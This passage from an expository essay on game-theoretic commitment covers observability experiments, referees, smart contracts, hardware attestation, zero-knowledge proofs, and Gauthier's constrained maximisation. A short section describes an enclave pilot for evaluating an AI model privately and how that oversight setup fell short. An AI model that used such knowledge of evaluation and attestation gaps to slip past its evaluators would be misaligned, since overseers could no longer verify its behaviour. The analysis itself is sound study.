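At a 10% error rate, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell predicts, but they moved towards S with practice. Another 22 students then played ten rounds at the same error rate. Three of the 11 leaders played S in the first round, and nine did so in each of the last three rounds. Oddly, choices in the group without noise did not settle down. Huck and Müller suspect that these students were bored, and add that some leaders may have wanted to be fair.

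Followers mostly believed the report in the envelope. In the noisy games they answered a reported S with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. The results in the last rounds are compatible with van Damme and Hurkens' mixed equilibrium, but few followers saw a reported C, so the experiment is a weak test of what the theory predicts in that case. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four variants of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

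One theoretical explanation for the gap is limited rationality. A small cost of looking at the leader's move can make commitment worthless, as noise can, but *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that the value returns if players aren't fully rational. Agents that reason more exactly than the students might therefore find commitment harder. A more important difference for Rose and Bill is that chance produced the false reports in Berlin, whereas a forger decides when to produce one. If a check fails on 1% of programs and Rose can find out which ones, she can make it fail whenever she wants by choosing one of them.

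### A referee who runs the code

The simplest safeguard is a referee whom both players trust. Rose and Bill each give the referee a program and a cap. The referee gives each program the other's code as input, runs both programs and distributes the caps according to their outputs. This arrangement satisfies all five conditions, as long as the referee is honest and accepts no changes after the deadline.

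Bill has a reason to bribe the referee. If the referee shows Rose's program a CliqueBot from Bill but runs DefectBot for him, Bill gets 3 instead of 2, so he would pay up to 1 for the swap. To deter this, the referee must stand to lose more than 1 by cheating, either through a damaged reputation or a penalty. Rose would lose 3 from the swap, so she would pay for an audit.

In the cap game, players with such a referee could do without programs by signing an ordinary contract to swap caps and letting the referee enforce it. Programs help when the players haven't met to agree on terms. They also help when the terms are too complicated for a referee to judge, because a referee who only runs the programs doesn't have to interpret anything.

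### Programs on a public ledger

A smart contract is a program on a public ledger, such as Ethereum's. Many computers run it and compare their results. It can hold digital money or other tokens and release them under fixed rules. If Rose and Bill had tokens instead of caps, each could deposit one in a contract. Anyone could read the code that controls the deposits, and no single referee could cheat them.

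A CliqueBot on Ethereum could look up another contract's code, but it would also have to check the contract's stored data and refuse to deal with any contract whose owner can alter it. Many contracts consist of a few lines that forward every request to a second program, whose address is in the stored data. Two such contracts can have identical code and behave differently, and whoever controls the address can replace the program later.

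Late rewriting is also a risk, since other users can often see a transaction before the ledger records it. Bill could read Rose's program while it is waiting to be recorded and get his own recorded first. Publishing the programs' fingerprints before their texts solves this here too.

The ledger controls only what is recorded on it. It can transfer a token that represents a cap, but someone has to hand over the cap. It also has no direct access to outside information, so a contract that depends on a delivery or a price needs someone to report it, and both players have to trust the report. The record itself is final only as long as the ledger's users agree not to change it. In 2016, after a thief drained a large investment fund on Ethereum, most users adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money.

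### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which program they are running. The manufacturer builds in a secret key, and the processor sets aside a protected area of memory called an enclave. When Rose loads a program there, the processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Bill checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the text she showed him.

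This proves that a genuine processor loaded that program. It doesn't prove that Rose will do what the program outputs, or that she has given it Bill's real text. If the program makes random choices, she may be able to restart it until she likes the result. The program has to close these gaps, for instance by accepting Bill's text only if he has signed it and by holding the only key to her deposit.

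Bill must also trust the chip's manufacturer and physical security. Researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial processors several times, and Rose could use such a key to sign a false statement about any program. If an attack costs thousands of dollars, nobody will mount one to gain a cap, but somebody might to profit from a large trade.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator wanted to test an AI model without leaking its own prompts, and the developer wanted to keep its code private. They used an enclave that ran only after both had approved the code, and they agreed in advance who would receive the result. The developer could black out sections of the code, but the evaluator could still approve those sections without reading them because they could call only methods from an approved list, none of which could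 access the network.

The pilot fell short of this design. Rebuilding the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, entirely from openly available components was too much work, so some proprietary code remained and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". This is worrying for Rose and Bill because an enclave can prove that a particular file is running, but Bill still has to know what the file does. The pilot also had an easier goal than theirs, since it only had to stop prompts from leaking, not predict how a program would treat an opponent.

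### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Rose could use one to prove what her program does while hiding its text. She publishes the program's fingerprint, and Bill fixes his own program. She then runs her program on the text of his and proves that a program with that fingerprint outputs "give" when given that text. Bill needs no trusted chip or referee to check the proof.

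Bill has to fix his program before he sees Rose's proof. Otherwise, he could learn from it that she is about to give her cap, and then keep his own. Rose also has to be bound by her program's output. A smart contract could meet both conditions by holding the deposits and releasing them only when both proofs arrive. The proofs would keep the programs private, which the ledger alone can't do.

Rose could also prove a general property of her program before play. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, shows that Bill needs to know only what his opponent plans to do "against a cooperator". As in Wärneryd's simpler example, each player sees only the class of the other's rule, but class 1 now contains every rule that cooperates with class 1, and class 2 contains the rest. It is an equilibrium for both players to use the rule "cooperate with class 1, defect against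 class 2", even though neither can tell whether the other is using that rule or always cooperating.

For a short program, Rose could probably prove that it belongs to class 1. For a large neural network, she would first have to find out whether it does, and nobody has a general method for that. Proving that a program produced a certain output also usually takes thousands of times more computing than running it, which is a serious obstacle for a large AI model, though it hardly matters for CliqueBot.

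Proving what one program does also doesn't rule out the use of another. If Rose proves that her program gives the cap but then has a different program act for her, Bill loses his cap even though the proof was correct.

### A jointly built successor

In online discussions of artificial agents, Tim Freeman proposed a way to deal with this second program. An agent could prove its source code by agreeing to be replaced. Rose and Bill would watch together as a new agent was built to run the code she had announced. She would then hand it everything she owns and shut down. Bill would not need to know whether the old Rose was telling the truth, because she would no longer control anything.

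Wei Dai extended the proposal to a merger, in which both agents build one successor and hand their resources to it. He conjectured that a merger allows exactly the same cooperation as common knowledge of source code. Others in the discussion tested this with a simple game in which the successor carries out a joint plan only if both players have named the same one. The game is close to the construction that Kalai and colleagues use for their folk theorem, and it supports the same payoffs as a program game if the plans may include lotteries.

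The successor's code can make it safe to transfer first. Suppose Rose transfers her cap and Bill doesn't transfer his. If the successor then does what Rose would have done alone, it keeps her cap, and she has lost nothing by going first. Once both have transferred, the successor swaps the caps and each side gains 2.

Dai wanted to do without courts, but the players still have to bargain and agree on a plan. Bill also can't be sure that Rose has handed over everything, since she may have hidden money or have an accomplice outside the merger. For most software, "watching the construction" also means inspecting a program on a computer that somebody owns. The players would need a trusted machine or an attested one, so the successor would inherit the weaknesses of whichever they chose.

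### People, firms and software

People can't exchange decision procedures in this sense. Rose has no written description of how she decides, and if she wrote one, nothing would make her follow it. But she can bind herself for a single deal by signing a contract, leaving a deposit or giving an agent instructions that she can't revoke.

Firms are a little closer, because a company's bylaws are a real text that a court may enforce, and changing them usually takes a vote. But much of the procedure that matters to a competitor is in private instructions and pay schemes, which puts firms in the situation that Katz analysed. Competition law is another obstacle, since two competitors that exchanged pricing rules to keep prices high would probably be breaking it.

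Exchange is most plausible for small programs that control digital assets on a ledger or a shared machine. Such programs can be short enough to understand, and they transfer the assets without first returning them to their users. A large AI model is a much worse candidate, even though it is software. A fingerprint can identify its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but Bill can't tell from them how it will treat him. The company that runs the model can also give it different instructions with each request.

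Such a model could still write a short conditional program, give the program control of a deposit, and let Bill verify both, as a person with a lawyer does. Bill would then not need to see how the model itself makes decisions.

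## Agents whose dispositions show without their choosing

People can't hand over a written copy of their decision procedure, but their faces, voices and reputations reveal some of it. If Bill can tell from talking to Rose that she would keep both caps, she has disclosed her procedure without deciding to. Her only remaining choice is what sort of person to be. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

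### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

Gauthier wanted to answer the Fool in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever one gains by it. Hobbes's own answer relied on a sovereign who punishes people for breaking their word. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, calls this a political answer. Gauthier wanted a moral one, in which people keep agreements without being forced to.

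He compares two dispositions, or settled ways of deciding. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that gives the highest payoff, given what others do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan if the plan is roughly fair and she expects to do better by following it than if everyone looked after themselves. If she doesn't expect the others to do their part, she acts like a straightforward maximiser. In the cap game, she gives her cap to another constrained maximiser and keeps it when she meets a straightforward one, much as FairBot would.

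In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines the argument in two steps. First, acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it gives the highest utility one can get in practice when dealing with similar people. Second, acting on the disposition is rational once someone has it.

The simplest case is one in which everyone's disposition is completely visible. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as weighing two competing arguments about this case. One favours the straightforward disposition, because keeping her cap earns Rose 1 more whatever Bill does. Gauthier rejects it because it treats Bill's choice as fixed, when Bill can see Rose's disposition and respond to it.

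His own argument takes Bill's response into account. If Bill is a constrained maximiser, Rose gets 2 by being one too and 0 by being a straightforward maximiser. If Bill is a straightforward maximiser, she gets 0 either way. The constrained disposition therefore never does worse. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, attributes the gain to the opportunities the disposition opens up, since a constrained maximiser doesn't choose more profitably once she has them.

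### Translucency

People's dispositions aren't completely visible to others. Derek Parfit raised this objection to an early version of the theory, and Gauthier replied by assuming only that people are translucent, meaning that others can identify their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Constrained maximisers then sometimes fail to recognise each other, and straightforward maximisers sometimes exploit them.

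Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser mistakes them for a constrained one and is exploited. Gauthier's payoffs are 1 for defecting on a cooperator, ⅔ for mutual cooperation, ⅓ for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

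Suppose Rose meets someone at random. Without cooperation or exploitation she gets ⅓. If she is a constrained maximiser, she gains a further ⅓ with probability rp and loses ⅓ with probability (1 − r)q, so she expects

⅓ + ⅓rp − ⅓(1 − r)q.

If she is straightforward, she gains a further ⅔ whenever she meets a constrained maximiser and fools them, so she expects

⅓ + ⅔rq.

The constrained disposition earns more if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Dividing by rq gives

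p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, p/q must be above 3. If only one in ten is, it must be above 11. Uzan-Milofsky also says, without giving figures, that the ratio has to rise as constrained maximisers become rarer. However common they are, p must still be more than twice q, so Uzan-Milofsky's suggestion that recognition hardly matters once they are common goes too far.

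The caps are slightly more favourable to cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the condition becomes p/q > 1½ + (1 − r)/(2r), so p/q must be above 2 when r is ½ and above 6 when r is 1/10.

These figures are demanding if people judge each other separately. If everyone reads everyone else correctly with probability d, two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability d², and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability 1 − d. To meet these figures with Gauthier's payoffs, d must exceed about 79% when r is ½ and about 92% when r is 1/10.

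As r approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit. So if anyone ever exploits them, the first few constrained maximisers in a population of straightforward maximisers do worse than their neighbours. Gauthier's condition can explain why cooperation continues where it is already common, but not how it began.

The argument also assumes that constrained maximisers can refuse to cooperate with people they recognise as straightforward maximisers. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival of cheating can't take steroids against that rival alone, because they are all in the same race. It is also unclear how anyone would stop a straightforward maximiser from using a lighthouse.

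Constrained maximisers can benefit from cooperating even when they don't exclude defectors. In an example of Sobel's, three people face a Prisoner's Dilemma and everyone knows that one of them will defect. If the other two cooperate, they get 3 each, and if all three defect, they get 2 each. If one of the two became a straightforward maximiser, the other would see this and stop cooperating too, so both have reason to remain constrained maximisers even though the third person free-rides.

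### The missing dispositions

Gauthier gives his agents only two dispositions to choose from, and Wärneryd objects that others are possible. An agent might cooperate with both types, or only with straightforward maximisers. Gauthier's two dispositions would then need rules for dealing with these agents, and each new rule creates another disposition to respond to.

Peter Danielson tried to put the argument on firmer ground in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by writing the agents as computer programs and letting them test each other. One of them, the conditional cooperator, cooperates with any agent that would cooperate with it. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if it has to do so to get the other's cooperation. With the cap game's payoffs, the row agent gets:

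| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the conditional one, and it gets 3 instead of 2 from an unconditional cooperator. If the best disposition is whichever pays most, then by Gauthier's test the best agent is one that takes advantage of harmless people, as PrudentBot does with CooperateBot. This is awkward for a theory of morality, though not for a payoff maximiser. Danielson's agents can read each other because he built them that way, so they can't show whether agents who were free to hide their dispositions would be readable.

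Sobel also objects that Gauthier has Rose choose her disposition while taking everyone else's as given, but if dispositions are visible, Bill may choose his after seeing hers. Rose could then do better than with either of Gauthier's dispositions by being disposed to return Bill's favour only some of the time, like the greedy program she could show first. So even if visibility lets Rose commit first, it doesn't follow that she should commit to a fair exchange.

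### Two people choosing at once

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's calculation applies at best to one person entering a population whose members follow fixed rules. In that case r is a fact about the population. If Bill is choosing his disposition too, he and Rose each have to work out what the other will choose.

Take the cap game with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2. Rose's expected payoff comes first:

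| | Bill becomes constrained | Bill becomes straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose becomes constrained** | 1.6, 1.6 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| **Rose becomes straightforward** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Both players becoming constrained is an equilibrium, but so is both becoming straightforward. Rose should become constrained only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that Bill will too. That threshold is low with these payoffs, but she can't infer from them that the chance exceeds it. Franssen concludes that two rational actors would both choose the constrained disposition only under very demanding assumptions.

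The table shows an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier later thought that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game instead of the Prisoner's Dilemma. By then he had also stopped defending many details of the 1986 theory, and in 2013 he gave up constrained maximisation.

### Whether it is rational to act on the disposition

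Suppose Rose has become a constrained maximiser. Bill saw this, gave her his cap and left town, and she still has her own cap. Sending it to him would leave her with 2, and keeping it would leave her with 3. Gauthier says it is rational to send it, because sending it follows from a disposition that was rational to have.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit agrees that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like Rose's but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. He imagines living on a desert island with a man who enslaves him with bomb threats. Neither can hide what he is like. Parfit protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for Parfit to keep the coconut and die, because he had good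 reason to become someone who ignores threats.

Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. The threat-ignorer no longer has that reason, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes that the disposition once saved the man's life and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring it has still made his life go better on the whole, so under the revised view he should die rather than hand over the coconut.

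Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is making one's life go better. This solves the problem on the island but ruins the argument about promises. Rose's disposition was useful while Bill was deciding whether to trust her. Now that he has gone, it only makes her give up a cap, unless someone else is watching and deciding whether to deal with her. If she could lose the disposition for long enough to keep the cap, then on this version of the view she should lose it. A program has the same weakness if its owner can replace it after the opponent has read it.

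Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person can't drop the disposition at will. Parfit answers that being unable to do otherwise doesn't make an act rational. An agent who can't bring himself to hand over the coconut still has no good reason to die.

Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that someone who rationally adopts a policy of retaliation can't consistently call the retaliation itself irrational. The philosopher David Lewis had rejected this inference, and Parfit defends him by arguing that the policy works if others believe in the intention to retaliate, and that carrying it out is an unwelcome side effect. Likewise, Bill gave his cap because of what Rose was like at the time, and nothing she does after he has left can change that.

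Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his view of rationality. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful even if it is false, and cites Gauthier's own example of a demon that rewards people for false beliefs about what is rational.

McClennen defends cooperation differently, with what he calls resolute choice. A resolute Rose decides on a plan and then prefers to carry it out because it was her plan. She now most wants to give her cap, so she isn't acting against her preferences. This may describe well how reliable people think. But when she acts, she cares about something besides the caps, so she isn't a payoff maximiser in the sense used here.

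CliqueBot gives the cap without evaluating whether doing so is rational, so the dispute does not affect its behaviour. But if an agent can reconsider, accepts Parfit's argument and can act on it, Bill should expect that agent to keep the cap, whatever disposition it showed him.

### Hiding and faking

Parfit also pointed out that Rose would do best to look trustworthy without being trustworthy. In his 1986 book, Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this reliably. He later gave up that claim and argued that the benefits of promising sincerely outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have broken unnoticed. Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone who can get away with insincerity. A clear conscience is one possible benefit, but he doubts that it is enough.

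In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Binmore (2006) calls the assumption that people can reliably see each other's dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and finds it in both Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank. He objects that if looking cooperative is advantageous, maximisers will learn to look cooperative while planning to defect. He adds that Charles Darwin considered and rejected the idea that people reliably signal their intentions through their expressions, and that newspapers are full of examples of successful deceit.

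The newspapers are weaker evidence against Gauthier than Binmore suggests, because translucency already allows for some successful deceit. Gauthier's argument fails only if there is too much of it. Suppose that p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and half the population are constrained maximisers. Then p/q is 9, well above the 3 that Gauthier's payoffs require. If the straightforward maximisers practise until q reaches 0.3, p/q falls to 3 and the two dispositions have the same expected payoff. Constrained maximisers can practise too, and Gauthier thought it rational for them to get better at spotting others' dispositions. Which side would improve faster is an empirical question.

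### Frank's emotional signals

Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make some signals too hard to fake. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out. Guilt therefore works like the deposit that Rose could leave with a third party, except that she could bribe the third party to return the deposit and has no similar way to avoid the guilt.

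Bill still has to know that Rose has a conscience. Frank thinks evolution favoured physical signs of emotion that people can't easily control. Wärneryd mentions supporting evidence from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who reported that liars tend to give themselves away through facial expressions they can't consciously control. A sign like this can work even if people can fake it. If the effort and practice of faking it reduce Rose's payoff by 1.5, she gets only 1.5 by deceiving Bill, less than the 2 she would get as an honest person.

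In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can predict each other's choices. They put students in groups of three and gave them half an hour to get to know each other. Each student then went to a separate room, played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for money with each of the other two, and predicted what each would do.

The students predicted the choices much better than chance. About 74% of the choices were cooperative and 26% were defections. The students predicted cooperation 81% of the time, and 81% of those predictions were right. Their predictions of defection were right about 57% of the time.

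But the students' predictions may not have been accurate enough to support Gauthier's argument. The figures imply that they correctly predicted about 89% of the cooperative choices but also expected cooperation in about 59% of the cases where the other player defected. Suppose that people in the cap game read each other this well, that 74% of them are constrained maximisers, and that two constrained maximisers judge each other independently. Two constrained maximisers would then recognise each other about 79% of the time. Straightforward maximisers would average about 1.3 and constrained maximisers about 1.0, even though the population is mostly cooperative and its members are fairly good judges of character. People who have known each other for years may be better judges than strangers after half an hour.

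Later studies also found a limited ability to predict cooperation. In a 2012 study by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, people watched contestants play a Prisoner's Dilemma on a television show. After hearing the contestants talk, viewers rated cooperation only about 7 percentage points more likely for those who went on to cooperate than for those who defected. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay found in 2016 that people who had met face to face predicted each other's choices better than chance if they had known about the game when they talked, but not if they learned about it afterwards. This suggests that they were detecting each other's plans for that game more than lasting dispositions, but Gauthier's and Frank's arguments require people to recognise dispositions.

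### Secret handshakes and mimics

Evolutionary models replace Rose's choice of disposition with a population in which types that earn more become more common. Arthur Robson showed in 1990 how cooperators might get started. Suppose everyone defects in the cap game and gets 0. A few mutants then appear with a new signal, which later writers call a secret handshake after the title of Robson's paper. They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and defect against everyone else. They get 2 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, so they spread however few there are. They avoid the problem that Gauthier's first constrained maximisers face because at first nobody can fake the signal.

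Then a mimic appears that gives the signal but defects. It gets a payoff of 3 from every cooperator it meets, so it spreads and cooperation collapses. Wärneryd makes the same point with an example from the biologists Hamilton and Dawkins. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors with green beards would do better than the cooperators. Robson concluded that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the signal brings cooperation only for a time. The improvement can last in games where the players want to coordinate on the better of two equilibria, because a mimic gains nothing by departing from the better equilibrium.

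CliqueBot is safe from mimics because it compares whole programs, whereas a defector can copy a beard or a smile without the behaviour that used to go with it.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) studied what happens after mimics, which copy the handshake but defect, spread and cause cooperation to collapse. Mutants with a new handshake can restart cooperation until new mimics arrive. Cooperation can therefore keep returning without becoming permanent, and it lasts longer if the handshake is hard to imitate.

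Recognising a type may also take effort. Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt studied trust in populations where people can pay to find out what kind of person they are dealing with. A version of the cap game illustrates their approach. Bill acts first and can pay 0.1 to learn whether Rose is trustworthy, meaning that she will return the favour if he gives his cap. Let r now be the share of trustworthy people among those he might meet. He expects 3r − 1 from giving without checking, 2r − 0.1 from checking first and 0 from keeping his cap. Checking is his best choice when r is between 5% and 90%.

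In that range, trustworthy people get 2 and cheats get 0, so trustworthy people become more common. Once they make up more than 90% of the population, Bill stops checking, so cheats get 3 and their share grows again. The population settles with about one cheat in ten. As with Alice and Bobble, cheats survive because people who expect honesty have no reason to pay for a check. If fewer than 5% of people are trustworthy at the start, nobody looks for them, so they gain nothing from being trustworthy.

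### Players who think their intentions may leak

Halpern and Pass have a weaker notion of visibility, in which players only need to believe that others might notice a change of plan. They call such players translucent because they may give away what they are about to do in a single game, whereas Gauthier uses the word for agents who show a lasting disposition.

Capraro and Halpern use this idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Suppose Rose intends to give her cap and thinks that Bill will give his with probability β. She also thinks that if she changed her mind, he would notice with probability α and keep his cap. If she sticks to her intention, she expects 3β − 1. If she switches to keeping her cap, she expects 3(1 − α)β. Giving is better for her when

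αβ > ⅓.

If she thinks there is an 80% chance that Bill will give his cap, she gives hers only if she puts the chance of a leak above about 42%. Even if she is certain he will, that chance must be above one in three, the same threshold as for a check that might catch her showing false code.

This calculation holds even if Bill can't notice anything. In most experiments he couldn't, because the players are anonymous and sit at separate computers. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often do notice. They cite research by Gilovich and colleagues that found liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

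The model also fits an otherwise puzzling result. Shafir and Tversky found that 63% of people defected in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they didn't know the other player's choice, but about 90% defected when they knew it. Once Rose knows Bill's choice, a leak can't change it, so she has no reason left to cooperate.

In larger groups, more people might notice a change of plan. Suppose each dollar paid into a common fund returns 50 cents to every member, and α and β are both ½. The model then predicts that contributing is worthwhile in groups of six or more. This agrees with experiments in which larger groups contributed more.

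Binmore explains the same kind of cooperation as a habit from everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish those who cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly more than half of players cooperate the first time. In related experiments on contributions to a common fund, about 90% of players contribute nothing after practice. This decline is consistent with both explanations, because Capraro and Halpern's players could also stop cooperating as they learn that others can't detect their intentions. Capraro and Halpern say that experiments still need to establish whether people believe they are translucent and how large α is.

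Such a belief can replace disclosure for a payoff maximiser only as long as the agent holds it. If Rose finds out that Bill can't see her change her mind, α falls to 0 and she keeps her cap.
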